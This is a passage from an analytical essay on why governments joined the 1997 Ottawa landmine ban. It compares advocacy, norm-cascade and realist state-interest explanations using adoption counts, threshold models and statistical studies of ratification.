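The ICBL was a coalition that did much of its lobbying through national campaigns, whose members could speak to their own governments as citizens. Mines Action Canada, the Canadian coalition, set up a free telephone line, organised letters to officials, recruited celebrities such as the singer Bruce Cockburn and had mine victims tell their stories. Its first meetings with officials produced little agreement, but they let campaigners explain the problem to the people who wrote the policy. The South African campaign brought together more than a hundred organisations, and some of its members had worked with the new ministers in the struggle against apartheid.

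Campaigners also used governments' concern for their reputations. At the conferences to review the 1980 convention, the ICBL kept what it called a "good guy" list of governments that supported a ban and gave it to journalists. A government could get onto the list by making a statement, and being left off was embarrassing. The list encouraged governments to declare support early, when doing so required little of them. It also created a public count of supporters, which states would have needed if they were to imitate one another.

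Canada included campaigners from Mines Action Canada in its negotiating teams at the review conference in 1995 and 1996. Price notes in his review that governments more often exclude activists once negotiations reach a crucial phase, although he finds other exceptions, even on security issues. The ICBL took an active part in preparatory meetings in 1996 and 1997, and held its own conferences in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America to win support and draft recommendations for the governments preparing the treaty.

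The campaign and the core group of friendly governments shared the work. The governments could host conferences, draft the text and speak to other governments as equals, while the campaigners supplied research and public pressure. In Ottawa in October 1996, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, told the NGOs they were "largely responsible for our being here today" and asked them to use the same arguments to get other foreign ministers to sign.

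The Ottawa process protected the ban from its opponents because no single government had a veto and governments selected themselves. A government had to support the October 1996 conference's declaration in favour of a ban to take part fully, though doubtful governments could attend as observers. Full participants at Oslo had likewise endorsed the declaration that governments made in Brussels in June 1997. Arms control talks usually bring together every important military power and then look for a text they can all accept. The Ottawa organisers fixed the goal first and invited whoever shared it. The disadvantage was that the governments that needed mines most had little reason to come.

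The ICBL would not accept exceptions, even to bring in the United States. When the American delegation brought a package of demands to Oslo, the campaign rejected all of it, mainly because it included an exception for mixed munitions. Senator Leahy, who had pressed his own government towards a ban for years, agreed that a treaty meant to stigmatise a weapon could not hold different countries to different standards. The refusal follows from the campaign's theory that the ban would be enforced mainly through disgrace. An exemption for the strongest army would have implied that mines were acceptable for any country with a good enough reason.

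The campaigners were much more flexible about verification. Like the negotiators, they preferred a treaty with many members to one with intrusive inspections. The ICBL therefore held to principle on what the treaty prohibited but compromised on how to verify compliance. Activists often argue over which approach works better, and Price says researchers cannot tell until someone systematically compares successful campaigns with failed ones.

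### The inflated figures

Many of the statistics that made mines a public issue were wrong. An early estimate put 35 million mines in Afghanistan. The figure later fell to 10 million, apparently because that was a round number, but even 10 million would have required Soviet forces to lay 3,000 mines a day for nine years. A Red Cross deminer calculated that the usual figure for Angola implied four jumbo jets full of mines arriving every day for twenty years. Few people questioned such numbers until the months before the signing. In September 1999 CNN was still reporting that armies and militias laid more than 40,000 mines a week, a figure that the ICBL had dropped and that Rutherford says had no factual basis.

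Rutherford blames the NGOs for many of these figures, but his footnotes show that some came from officials. Patrick Blagden, a UN demining expert, suggested there might be more than 200 million mines worldwide. The US State Department estimated 80 to 110 million in 1994 and lowered this to between 59 and 69 million in 1998. Campaigners repeated the highest numbers and journalists did not check them, but a government trying to verify the claims in 1995 would have found its allies publishing similar ones.

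Price concedes in his review that experts have influence because people regard them as sources of objective knowledge, and that they often lose that influence when their objectivity is in doubt. By that reasoning, the false counts of mines in the ground were a serious risk for the campaign. It escaped the consequences partly because the doubts came late, and partly because more reliable hospital records and surveys of amputees already supported a ban, however many mines there were.

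The errors weaken one version of the advocacy account, in which governments learned the facts and drew the right conclusion. If anything, they support the claim that the campaign was effective, because governments seem to have responded to the problem as campaigners described it rather than to its measured size.

### How much of the result the campaign explains

Rutherford shows in detail how campaigners got the issue discussed, but he writes that any claim that states signed because of the NGOs' agenda setting is "hypothetical". He was also close to the events. He testified for the campaign's side at a 1994 Senate hearing on mines and wrote about the work of a mine survivors' organisation, and he relies a good deal on Williams and Goose. This doesn't make his account false, but people who ran or supported a successful campaign are likely to notice its effects more readily than what would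 have happened anyway.

Public opinion is a weak part of the advocacy account. Campaigners spent much of their effort persuading the public, and on this account governments presumably followed because voters cared. Rutherford cites a 1996 Gallup poll that asked people in 21 countries whether their country should sign a ban. Support was lowest in Japan, at 58 per cent, and the United States, at 60 per cent, but reached 83 per cent in Russia and 82 per cent in India. Japan signed the treaty, and Russia and India did not. Widespread approval therefore did not determine which governments joined, although it may have mattered where voters could punish a government that refused.

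The strength of the campaign does not neatly separate the countries that joined the treaty from those that did not, either. Three of the ICBL's six founders were American. They had a determined ally in the Senate, which voted 100 to 0 in 1993 to extend the moratorium on exports, and in 1994 Clinton became the first leader to speak at the United Nations about the need for a ban. Few countries had a campaign with such resources and access, but the United States did not join. Supporters of the advocacy account can fairly reply that campaigns have to overcome resistance, and that the American armed forces resisted more than most, but this explains the difference by military interests.

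Price finds that activists do best where domestic groups can take up the cause, or at least where leaders care about their country's reputation. Sikkink herself has asked whether advocacy therefore works best where it is needed least. Price also suggests that the 1990s may have been unusual because left-of-centre governments held power across much of the West. Canada's Liberals had taken office in 1993 and widened consultation with NGOs on foreign policy, and Labour won in Britain seven months before the signing. If such governments were already inclined to agree, the campaign may have needed only to give them a proposal. Price thinks this is too simple, since activists can help create the political openings they later use, but he leaves the question open.

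Later campaigns also face different conditions. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, report that 130 countries now restrict NGOs' access to foreign money, and that many governments monitor activists digitally. Campaigners can reach the public much more cheaply than in the 1990s, but so can their opponents, and conservative networks have copied liberal networks' methods. Technology's contribution to the ICBL is easy to exaggerate. Popular accounts give the internet much of the credit for the mine ban, but Price observes that close studies of activism hardly mention it.

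In his 1998 article, Price argues that moral persuasion mattered most early on, when campaigners had to convince the first governments that mines were unacceptable, and that emulation became more important later, as other governments looked at what their peers had done. He does not claim that the campaign persuaded all 122 signatories. His view is close to Finnemore and Sikkink's, so the advocacy and cascade accounts agree on much. They differ most over the late joiners. If campaigners still mattered at that stage, governments facing an active national campaign should have joined sooner than similar governments without one, whereas a local campaign should have made little difference by the second half of 1997 if imitation had taken over.

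## Cheap to give up: the state-interest account and other sceptical views

Sceptics doubt that most governments needed a push to give up mines, which the cascade and advocacy accounts both assume. On the state-interest account, a government with no dangerous neighbour and no plans to lay mines could sign the treaty without losing anything it wanted. The number of signatures in 1997 would then mostly reflect how many governments were in that position.

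### The realist case

This view rests on realism, the theory that states have no authority above them to protect them and so put their own survival first. John Mearsheimer, one of realism's best-known defenders, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that international rules reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. He also argued that governments worry about relative gains, meaning whether a rival will gain more from an agreement than they will. Governments therefore cooperate most easily where little is at stake.

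Neorealism is the version of realism that explains what states do by their relative power and ignores differences in how they are governed. Mearsheimer was not writing about mines, but Rutherford, who rejects the theory, works out what a neorealist would say about them. A neorealist would say that states with no use for mines agreed not to use them, while states that relied on them stayed out. That would explain why opposition was heaviest in tense regions such as the Middle East. On this view the norm is epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the behaviour but does not cause it.

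Rutherford adds two more arguments that a neorealist could make. One is that mines were no longer useful, so banning them threatened nobody's interests. The other is that the treaty is meaningless without the major powers. He supports the second argument by citing Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, who held that a general theory of international politics has to be about the great powers because they shape the conditions in which all other states act. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if mines had become useless to everyone, the strongest armies would have had no reason to keep them. The realist case is more convincing if mines were more useful to some states than to others, and the states that valued them least joined.

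Price objected in his 1998 article that insecure states joined too, among them Angola, Cambodia and Croatia. This is a good answer to the claim that only safe countries signed. Croatia is the best example, since its war with Serb forces had ended only two years before it signed. Cambodia's government was still fighting the Khmer Rouge. Angola is a poor example, because its army kept laying mines after the government signed.

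Even the good examples don't show that these governments acted against their interests. In a civil war both sides use mines, and a government that hopes to govern the whole country afterwards would inherit all of them. It could reasonably decide that a ban would bring more gains than losses. So Price's reply refutes the simple claim that insecurity keeps states from joining, but not the broader claim that states join when they expect to benefit.

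The case of Greece is consistent with the argument about relative gains, even though Greece signed in 1997 and its rival Turkey did not. Greece ratified only in September 2003, on the same day that Turkey joined. It was willing to announce its intention by signing alone, but it waited for Turkey before accepting the treaty's obligations.

Rutherford himself replies by pointing to the countries that made mines. He quotes the campaign's monitoring report for 1999, which found that the number of producing states had fallen from 54 to 16. Eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years had signed and stopped production: Belgium, Bosnia, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom. This refutes the claim that only countries without a mine industry gave up the trade. It is weaker evidence that the eight gave up something they needed,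 because all of them are in Europe and seven had belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Pact, whose confrontation had just ended.

Rutherford counters Waltz by pointing out that the major powers also changed their policies while refusing to sign the treaty. India supported a ban on all transfers, and Russia suspended exports. The United States capped its stockpile and said it would stop using mines in 2006 if it had found and fielded alternatives. Rutherford takes these steps as a sign that the norm was reaching states outside the treaty. They support the realists more than he allows, because none of them required a state to give up much, and the American promise depended on finding alternatives first. He also writes that the major powers adopted stricter policies after the signing, but the American export moratorium had already begun in 1992.

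### The same behaviour for separate reasons

Two American law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, offer a more precise version of the sceptical argument in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They describe a coincidence of interest, in which states behave alike because each benefits from the behaviour whatever the others do. An outsider may think the states are following a rule when each is only doing what suits it. They contrast this with cooperation, in which each state would prefer to break the rule but keeps it so that others will too.

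In an earlier article on customary law, Goldsmith and Posner discussed the supposed rule that navies must not capture coastal fishing boats in wartime. They argued that navies usually left the boats alone because the boats were worth little, and seized them when they had a reason to. Mines could be a similar case if most of the governments that renounced them had little use for them.

A simple inequality shows where this differs from the cascade account. Let *c* be what a government loses militarily by giving up mines, and *b* the benefits of joining that do not depend on how many others have joined. Let *s*(*n*) be the social pressure to join, which grows with the number of members, *n*. A government joins when

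*b* + *s*(*n*) > *c*.

If states' interests merely coincided, *b* was already greater than *c* for most of them and social pressure had no effect. If there was a cascade, *c* was greater than *b* for many governments, and they joined only once *n* was large enough for social pressure to make up the difference. The 122 signatures are consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the late joiners would still have joined if few others had.

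The sceptical view does not easily explain the timing. If joining was already worthwhile for most governments, it is odd that none had banned mines before 1995. Rutherford (2000), in *A theoretical examination of disarming states*, writes that every state opposed a ban when the campaign began. The military value of mines cannot have changed much between 1995 and 1997, so it cannot by itself explain why governments suddenly changed their positions.

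Sceptics can reply that states hadn't banned mines earlier because nobody had asked them to. A defence ministry has no reason to spend time outlawing a weapon it doesn't use until somebody presents it with a text, and the treaty was ready for signature only in December 1997. This explains why so many states signed at once, but not why governments announced national bans or declared their support before there was a treaty to sign. It also means the campaign still had an important role, which was to get governments to consider a ban.

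Rutherford makes much the same distinction. He thinks neorealism can explain why states signed but not how the norm arose, because a theory about states and their power leaves out the organisations that put mines on the agenda. He is right about the agenda. But most people who ask why the ban spread so fast want to know why governments signed, and he concedes that neorealism can explain that.

Price's more ambitious reply is that the campaign changed what governments took their interests to be. Armies had not considered civilian injuries years after a war when choosing their weapons. Campaigners made governments take those injuries into account, which can lead a government to reject mines even if they work as well as before. Britain, for example, reversed its policy within months in 1997 while its army's needs stayed the same. Neorealists can't easily attribute this to the election of a new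 government, because their theory treats states as if their internal politics made no difference.

This reply doesn't refute the broader state-interest account, because a new government can have its own reasons for joining, such as keeping an election promise. But if any reason a government might have counts as an interest, the account fits every possible outcome and so predicts nothing. It is worth testing only if someone can say in advance what a government stands to lose. The military loss from giving up mines meets that condition better than anything else in the inequality, because outsiders can estimate it without looking at whether the government signed.

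### Why good compliance may prove little

Supporters of the treaty often point out that its members have mostly complied with it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) gave a general reason for caution about such evidence in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who noticed that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little.

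Downs and his colleagues argued that those scholars had overlooked a selection effect. Governments choose which treaties to write and which to join. If they mostly choose treaties that require little of them, compliance will be high, but this is no evidence of whether they would comply with a demanding one. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which they define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

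If a country that has no mines and wants none joins the ban and complies, a compliance rate counts it as one success. A country with a million mines along a hostile border also counts as one success if it joins and complies, even though it has to reorganise its defences to do so and the first country has to do nothing.

Downs and his colleagues also argued that deep agreements need strong enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows with what a state has given up. The Mine Ban Treaty has no permanent inspectorate, so if its members comply, it may be because most of them are not tempted to cheat. Rutherford accepts that some governments might sign such a treaty without worrying about compliance. He cites the historian Geoffrey Best, who called legal prohibitions of weapons without verification "mere ploughings of the sand".

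Rutherford's defence of the treaty does little to answer the sceptics. He argues that it has advantages even without verification, one being that most states that sign "give up nothing they need to defend themselves", which is almost exactly what the sceptics say. He also suggests that so many governments would not have signed without verification unless there was wide agreement that mines were wrong. But they may not have feared being cheated, a possibility he also considers, since a neighbour with a secret store of anti-personnel mines is much less dangerous than one with a secret nuclear weapon.

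The selection argument limits what we can infer from compliance, but it doesn't prove that this treaty is shallow. Beier, a Canadian political scientist and critic of the campaign, writes that by the end of 2002 the movement could point to the destruction of tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Some of those mines were probably old and due for disposal, but others were still usable, and governments probably would not have destroyed those without a treaty. The treaty's depth therefore has to be estimated country by country.

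Members whose security worsens after they join are an especially good test of the treaty, because the ban becomes a greater military disadvantage while their legal obligation stays the same. If they keep the ban anyway, the treaty is restraining them. If they leave, as several European members gave notice of doing in 2025, their earlier compliance probably depended a good deal on feeling safe.

### What governments gained by joining

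Governments gave up little by joining, and they could also gain from it. Joining could bring prestige, especially to middle powers, countries with some diplomatic influence but no great military strength. Rutherford describes how Canada went from being a "faithful NATO arms-control follower" in the Cold War to leading on disarmament, a role the major powers had left open. He adds that Canadian campaigners gave Axworthy the political cover he needed to take up the issue. By helping him, the campaigners got a treaty and also built public support for the minister's new foreign policy.

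Joining also gave a government grounds to criticise others. Rutherford counts this among the treaty's advantages because it makes keeping mines politically harder. A realist could call this a relative gain, because a country that does not need mines loses nothing by the ban, while a rival that needs them must give them up or face criticism.

For countries with mined land, the gain was more tangible. The treaty gives members a right to seek and receive help, and obliges those that can afford it to support clearance and the care and rehabilitation of victims. Rutherford notes that the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons contain no such provision for victims. A poor country with mined fields had to clear them anyway, and joining improved its chances of getting someone else to pay. But help also came from outside the treaty. The United States increased its spending on clearance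 and victims after it decided not to join, so at least one large donor's money did not depend on its own membership.

Aid fits the state-interest account better than prestige does, because a government can value money for clearance without caring what anyone thinks about mines. But Canada could gain prestige by leading a ban only if other governments and their voters admired the ban, which means some of the norm was already in place. Finnemore and Sikkink would count this prestige as esteem, one of the motives that drive their cascade. To be a real alternative to theirs, the state-interest account has to rest mainly on governments losing little militarily by giving up mines, with aid as a further reason for the countries that needed it.

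### Partnership or elite project

Other sceptics accept that campaigners mattered but question whom they represented. Kenneth Anderson (2000), in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines, the Role of International Non-governmental Organizations*, addresses the claim that the treaty made international law more democratic because it came "from below". Anderson, an American law professor, knew the campaign from inside because he had earlier run the arms division of Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the ICBL.

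He disputes each part of the claim. He doubts that an "international civil society" exists, if the phrase means something democratic that rises from ordinary people, and he doubts that democratic processes can exist at the global level. In his view, genuine democracy is local. He sees the Ottawa process as a step in the rise of transnational elites, whose influence grew at the expense of democratic politics within countries.

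The campaigners describe how they worked in similar terms. In a statement to the treaty's members, Human Rights Watch (2011) called the process a partnership of NGOs, committed governments, the ICRC and UN agencies. It recalled meetings, some sponsored by governments and some by NGOs, that produced action plans with specific tasks and a named person or body responsible for each. This sounds like a well-run joint project among professionals. The campaigners are proud that a fairly small number of people who knew each other got a great deal done, and Anderson distrusts the process for the same reason.

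Anderson's criticism is stronger against the rhetoric than against the treaty. Nobody elected the ICBL, and its large membership does not show that the public in any country had authorised it to speak for them. But no government was bound until it ratified, and in most democracies ratification required the consent of an elected parliament. Even if an elite made the treaty, majorities supported signing it in every country that the 1996 Gallup poll covered.

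Beier (2003), in *Emailed applications are preferred*, is more concerned about the people who live with mines. His title comes from two job advertisements that the ICBL published in 2000. The campaign asked for a university degree, good English and strong computer skills, and preferred applications by email to an address in Washington. Few people in the most heavily mined parts of the world could have applied, or even seen the advertisements.

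Beier argues that this was typical of how the campaign divided its work. None of its six founding organisations came from a country with a mine problem. Groups in mined countries cleared mines, helped victims and lobbied their own governments, while the coordinating body and the larger Northern organisations worked across borders and dealt with the United Nations. Williams and Goose themselves recalled that the campaign expanded on a large scale in Africa and Asia only after they had consolidated the network in the North. Beier accepts there were good practical reasons for this, such as cheaper telephones and easier travel, but he thinks "globalising elements of Northern civil society" describes the movement more accurately than "global civil society".

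Beier argues that the internet largely explains both why the campaign worked and why it left people out. Price's finding that close studies of activism hardly mention the internet weakens that part of the argument. The rest still holds, because the campaign's leaders would have been just as Northern without the internet.

Both critics' work makes it less plausible that masses of ordinary people forced their governments to act, as one version of the advocacy account holds. Neither denies that the campaign had an effect, and Beier says there is little room to question that its role was pivotal. But Beier also compares it with the peace movements of the late 1960s and early 1980s. Those movements had mass followings, but they mostly addressed their own governments and had far less access to diplomats than the ICBL did, so access may have mattered more than the number of supporters.

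That raises the question of how independent the campaigners were. Hynek's *Humanitarian Arms Control* re-examines how the Canadian government dealt with the NGOs in Mines Action Canada between 1993 and 1997, and looks at who produced, funded and used knowledge about security. He draws on "governmentality", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the ways authorities govern people without simply giving them orders. A ministry that works closely with its critics may be responding to their pressure, or it may be using them to promote a policy it already wants. The meetings and joint delegations would look much the same in either case.

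Beier also notes that because people believed the ban came from activists who cared only about the victims, they had less reason to suspect the governments that signed the treaty of ulterior motives. A government with selfish reasons to join would therefore have been happy to credit the campaigners, so official praise for the NGOs is weak evidence of their influence.

### "Dubious military utility"

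Rutherford is closer to the sceptics than his criticism of neorealism suggests. At the start of *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* he limits his conclusion about the power of NGOs to weapons that cause humanitarian harm and have "a dubious military utility", and he repeats the condition at the end. He does not claim that a similar campaign could take away a weapon that armies consider essential.

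Rutherford offers two reasons why the movement to abolish nuclear weapons has achieved less than the mine campaign. First, it relied on legal and medical experts and, unlike the mine campaign, had no survivors to put in front of governments. Second, a hidden violation of a nuclear ban could threaten a country's security, while violations of a mine ban would not. He doesn't choose between them. The first reason belongs to the advocacy account, but the second is the state-interest account and would apply however good the campaigners were.

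Even if campaigns of this kind succeed only against weapons of doubtful value, a weapon's low value is not enough to make them succeed. Mines were presumably no more useful in 1985 than in 1995, but no government banned them in 1985.

Doubts about the military value of mines may have come partly from the campaign itself. Rutherford says that NGOs taught governments about the limited military utility of mines, although the ICBL officially avoided that argument. If officers had privately thought little of mines for years, mines were already easy to give up and the campaign took advantage of that. But if their doubts spread only after campaigners had made them defend the weapon, the campaign helped make mines easy to give up, which is how realists explain the bans.

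## What the adoption record can and cannot show

If governments joined the mine ban because others had, support should have grown faster once enough of them had joined. Finnemore and Sikkink place that threshold at May 1997, when sixty states backed a ban. The published counts do rise faster at about that time. But the requirements for being counted as a supporter changed over time, and support can accelerate like this without any imitation.

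### The counts of supporting states

| Date | Governments | What they had done | Rise since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | A handful | Declared support for a ban | |
| April 1996 | 30 | Declared support for a ban | About 3.5 a month |
| Early October 1996 | 50 | Backed the Ottawa declaration, a promise to seek a binding ban | About 3.5 a month |
| May 1997 | 60 | Supported the ban, in Finnemore and Sikkink's words | About 1.4 a month |
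| Eve of the Brussels conference, June 1997 | 74 | Announced support before the conference opened | 8 to 18 a month, depending on the day in May |
| Close of the conference, 27 June 1997 | 97 | Endorsed the Brussels declaration, a promise to negotiate a full ban | 23 in four days |
| 3–4 December 1997 | 122 | Signed the treaty | About 5 a month |

At face value, these figures favour the cascade account. The total grew by fewer than three governments a month in the twenty months before May 1997, and by nine or ten a month from then until the signing.

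However, most of that growth came in a single burst. Of the 62 governments added after the May count, 37 were on the list by the end of June. Finnemore and Sikkink place the cascade in late 1997, but the total rose by only about five a month over those months, not much faster than in 1996.

That comparison understates the pace in late 1997 a little, because fewer governments were left to win over by then. If sixty states were a third of the total, there were about 180. In April 1996 some 150 of them had not declared support, and 20 of those (13 per cent) did so in the next six months. After Brussels 83 remained, and 25 of them (30 per cent) had signed by December. So a government that had not yet backed the ban was roughly twice as likely to do so in the second half of 1997 as in mid-1996, even though signing a treaty was a bigger commitment than making a statement.

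The changing measure is a bigger difficulty, because the tipping point moves by years depending on which measure is used. The 141 governments that voted in favour at the UN in November 1996 were already more than double the one-third threshold, but ratifications did not reach a third until early 1999. The totals are also net figures, so a government that backed an early declaration and then refused to sign disappears from the last row. The United States, which Finnemore and Sikkink describe as an early supporter of the norm, did something like this.

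The jumps also coincide with the conferences in Ottawa in October 1996, Brussels in June 1997 and Ottawa again that December, where governments had to say yes or no in public. If ministries had decided at an even pace but announced their decisions only at conferences, the totals would still have risen in steps.

The signature dates don't help us choose between the rival explanations, because they are nearly all the same. The Arms Control Association's *Signatories and States Parties to the 1997 Ottawa Landmine Convention* (1999) lists states alphabetically with their dates. Of the first 21, from Algeria to Cambodia, 20 signed on 3 or 4 December 1997, and Belize signed the following February. According to Landmine Monitor (2014), the ICBL's yearly survey, the treaty stayed open for signature until 1 March 1999. Only about a dozen more governments signed in those fifteen months, when pressure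 to conform should have been at its strongest because two thirds of the world's states had already signed. Either the remaining governments needed far more pressure than the rest, or they had reasons for not signing that no amount of pressure would overcome.

Ratification is a better measure, because it meant the same thing throughout and governments did it on different days. The Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* (1997) lists Canada, Ireland and Mauritius as the first three to ratify. The association's *The Road to 40* (1998) counts 45 members by the end of September 1998, and its *The Ottawa Convention* counts 67 shortly before the treaty took effect in March 1999. Rutherford gives 101 for 2000. Membership therefore grew by a little over four states a month until early 1999 and by about two a month afterwards.

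The pace of ratification held steady until one third of all states had joined and then fell, whereas a tipping point would have made it rise. This is limited evidence against tipping, because most of these governments had already decided to join when they signed, and the date of ratification depended largely on how quickly their parliaments acted. The first members may also have been the ones with the least to arrange. Any evidence of a tipping point would have to come from the counts of declared support, but what those counts measure keeps changing.

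### How a threshold model works

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) gave a precise form to the idea that adoption can tip, twenty years before Finnemore and Sikkink wrote. It describes choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. A government's threshold for joining the mine ban is the smallest number of members *n* for which *b* + *s*(*n*) > *c*, meaning that the gains from joining exceed the military loss.

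Suppose there are ten states, A to J. A will join regardless of what the others do. B will join once there is one member, C once there are two, and so on up to J, which needs nine. When A joins, B follows. That makes two members, so C joins, and so on until all ten have joined.

If B needs two members before it joins instead of one, A still joins, but B and C are then both waiting for a second member and everyone else is waiting for more. The treaty stays at one member, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

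For any group, let *F*(*n*) be the number of states whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* states are members in one round, *F*(*n*) will be members in the next, and membership stops growing when *F*(*n*) = *n*. *F*(1) is 2 in the first group, so membership keeps growing, but it is 1 in the second, so membership stops at one state.

Granovetter's own version has a hundred people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99, and a second crowd that differs by only one person. He imagines newspapers reporting that a crowd of radicals rioted in the first case, and that a lone troublemaker broke a window while solid citizens looked on in the second. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

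The same results appear with a less artificial line-up, Granovetter's example of a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. By his equation, the riot stops at about four people if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins if it is 13. Macy and Evtushenko write in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter moved attention from how much people want something on average to how those wants are distributed.

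The mine ban's long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that nearly every government had come to think mines were wrong. A ban that stalled at twenty states might have had almost as much underlying support. Even a weak state can matter because of when it joins. Belgium, the first to ban mines at home, behaved like state A. The next state to ban them may have mattered as much as Britain or France did later, which is a different idea of a critical state from Finnemore and Sikkink's.

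The model gives no reason to expect tipping at one third, or at any other fixed share. Among states A to J, one joins in each round, so states imitate each other without ever reaching a tipping point. Adoption speeds up only where many states' thresholds are close together. One third could be a general rule only if governments' thresholds clustered around the same share for women's suffrage as for landmine bans, and nobody has explained why they would.

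The simple version also assumes that governments respond to how many have joined so far, but in 1997 they could respond to how many they expected to sign in Ottawa in December. It counts every member equally, though some governments cared about one particular state. Greece waited for Turkey, and no number of other countries would have been a substitute.

### A fast rise with no imitation

Suppose instead that every government ignores what the others do. The burden of joining is 0 for the first of ten states, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9, and each state joins once its burden is zero or less. One state joins immediately. Then something lowers every state's burden by 3 a year. There are four members after one year, seven after two and ten after three.

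That rise is steady, but different starting costs can easily produce one that looks like tipping. If the costs are 0, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and fall by 3 a year as before, membership goes from one to one to seven to ten. The jump occurs because most of the states have similar costs, so the common fall makes them ready to join at about the same time. An observer who saw the long wait, the sudden rush and the levelling off might well call this a cascade.

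Several things could have caused a common fall in the case of mines. The end of the Cold War removed the prospect of a large land war in central Europe. The Red Cross study of 1996 cast doubt on the weapon's effectiveness. The ICBL's publicity reached many capitals in the same months and made keeping mines more embarrassing everywhere. From late 1996, governments also had a draft treaty to agree to. The end of the Cold War is part of the state-interest account and the publicity is part of the advocacy account, so either account can explain the curve without imitation.

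A shared shock can lead many governments to sign a treaty quickly. The UN convention against the financing of terrorism, adopted by the General Assembly in 1999, had 42 signatories before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 131 three months later. That is a steeper rise than the mine ban's. The governments had all seen the same attacks, though they were no doubt also watching each other. Many signatories then took a long time to ratify.

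The difficulty is general, because the number of members at any moment is the same for every state still outside, and it rises over time. Anything else that changed over the same period and affected every state, such as news coverage or relations between the great powers, will be just as closely associated with new members. To detect imitation, a researcher has to compare states that were under different amounts of pressure to imitate at the same time.

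Treaty membership varies by region. Of the 67 members in early 1999, nearly a third were European, 16 were African and 15 were from Latin America and the Caribbean. The pattern was much the same in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*, updated to August of that year, lists the large majority of countries in those regions as members, compared with about half of the countries in the Middle East and North Africa and in Asia and the Pacific.

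Adoption clustered by region, as all three accounts predict. If governments copy their neighbours, bans should spread within regions. A realist would equally expect clustering, because neighbours share enemies or the lack of them. Campaigning could also produce it, because the ICBL held its conferences region by region.

### Statistical studies of who joined and when

Researchers usually study when states join a treaty by using survival analysis, also called event history analysis. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients live after a treatment. For each year, it estimates how the characteristics of the states still outside the treaty affect their chance of joining that year. It therefore uses information about late joiners and states that never join, which a simple count of members leaves out. Researchers apply it to ratification rather than signature because the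 signature dates hardly differ.

The study closest to the question is *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas 2023), which analyses three treaties together. When Karlas wrote, the 1980 convention had 125 members, the mine ban had 164, and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions had 110, out of the 197 states that he counted as able to join each. He argues that democracies ratify such treaties more readily, as do countries in regions where many others have ratified, and that an insecure external environment prevents or delays ratification. How much a particular treaty would harm a country's security can strengthen or weaken these effects.

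Karlas aims this argument at the constructivists, who include Finnemore, Sikkink and Price. He accepts their explanation of how the treaties came about, but objects that global socialisation cannot explain why some states joined and others didn't, because all of them were exposed to it.

The objection is sound against the view that social pressure alone decides whether a state adopts a ban, but not against a threshold model, in which the same pressure moves some states and not others, depending on what each has to lose. His regional variable may even measure imitation among nearby states. In effect, his result combines the accounts, since peers encourage governments to adopt bans and danger deters them, but it doesn't establish how much of the peer influence is copying.

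Karlas's earlier conference paper, *Multilateral arms control*, is broader, covering eight treaties and 205 states from 1963 to 2018. He defines a country's peers as the other members of its political and institutional networks, whether or not they are neighbours. He again found that democracy and ratification by peers raised the chance of joining, and that owning the weapon a treaty covers and facing outside threats modified these effects. An effect from these peers is better evidence of imitation than an effect from neighbours, because two members of the same organisation may be far apart and have different enemies. But governments choose which organisations to join, and those that choose the same ones tend to be similar already.

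In *Regulating Conflict*, Wallace found that states with a history of war were slower to ratify the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their two 1977 protocols, whether they had won or lost. He suggests that they wanted to keep their freedom of action for the next war. Campaigners had reason to hope that suffering in war would instead make governments keener on rules about war, and the membership of Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique in the mine ban treaty seems to support them.

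On the other hand, *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control* (Risse, 2025) used votes and speeches in the UN General Assembly and found that, overall, states in civil wars supported conventional arms control more. Risse argues that this is because governments design these measures to restrict mainly the arming of rebels.

The two findings are compatible, because a vote commits a government to less than ratification does, and Wallace looked at past wars while Risse looked at current ones. The 1977 protocols also protected guerrillas and rebels, which a threatened government would be unlikely to welcome. Risse's result supports the suggestion that Angola and Cambodia had their own interests in a mine ban. The support is imperfect, because the ban legally restricts the government's army but reaches rebels only indirectly.

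Scholars have long said that governments oppose arms control mainly because of threats from other states. Risse (2024) points out in *External threats and state support for arms control* that the evidence for this had come from a small number of cases. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, he argues in later work that smaller states support arms control less when they have a major power as a rival, because major powers shape the negotiations to suit themselves. That reasoning should have been weak in 1997, when the major powers either stayed away or failed to get what they wanted.

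He also finds that democracies support controls on conventional weapons whoever proposes them, but show greater support for nuclear controls only when other democracies take the initiative, as the centre reports in *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*. Which governments lead a campaign may therefore matter more as the weapon becomes more dangerous.

Democracy comes up more often in these studies than any other factor, and it is also the hardest to assign to one account. Campaigners can work openly in a democracy, which fits the advocacy account. Democracies may also care more about their standing with one another, which fits the cascade account. In the 1990s, many of them were also in safe regions with friendly neighbours, so they had less to lose by giving up mines.

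### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A useful test would start with the date each government decided to sign, because the decisions were spread over many months while the signatures fall on two days. A researcher would then need to estimate what each state stood to lose by signing, without looking at whether it joined. The estimate would take into account the state's stockpiles, production and recent use of mines, and whether it had a hostile land border.

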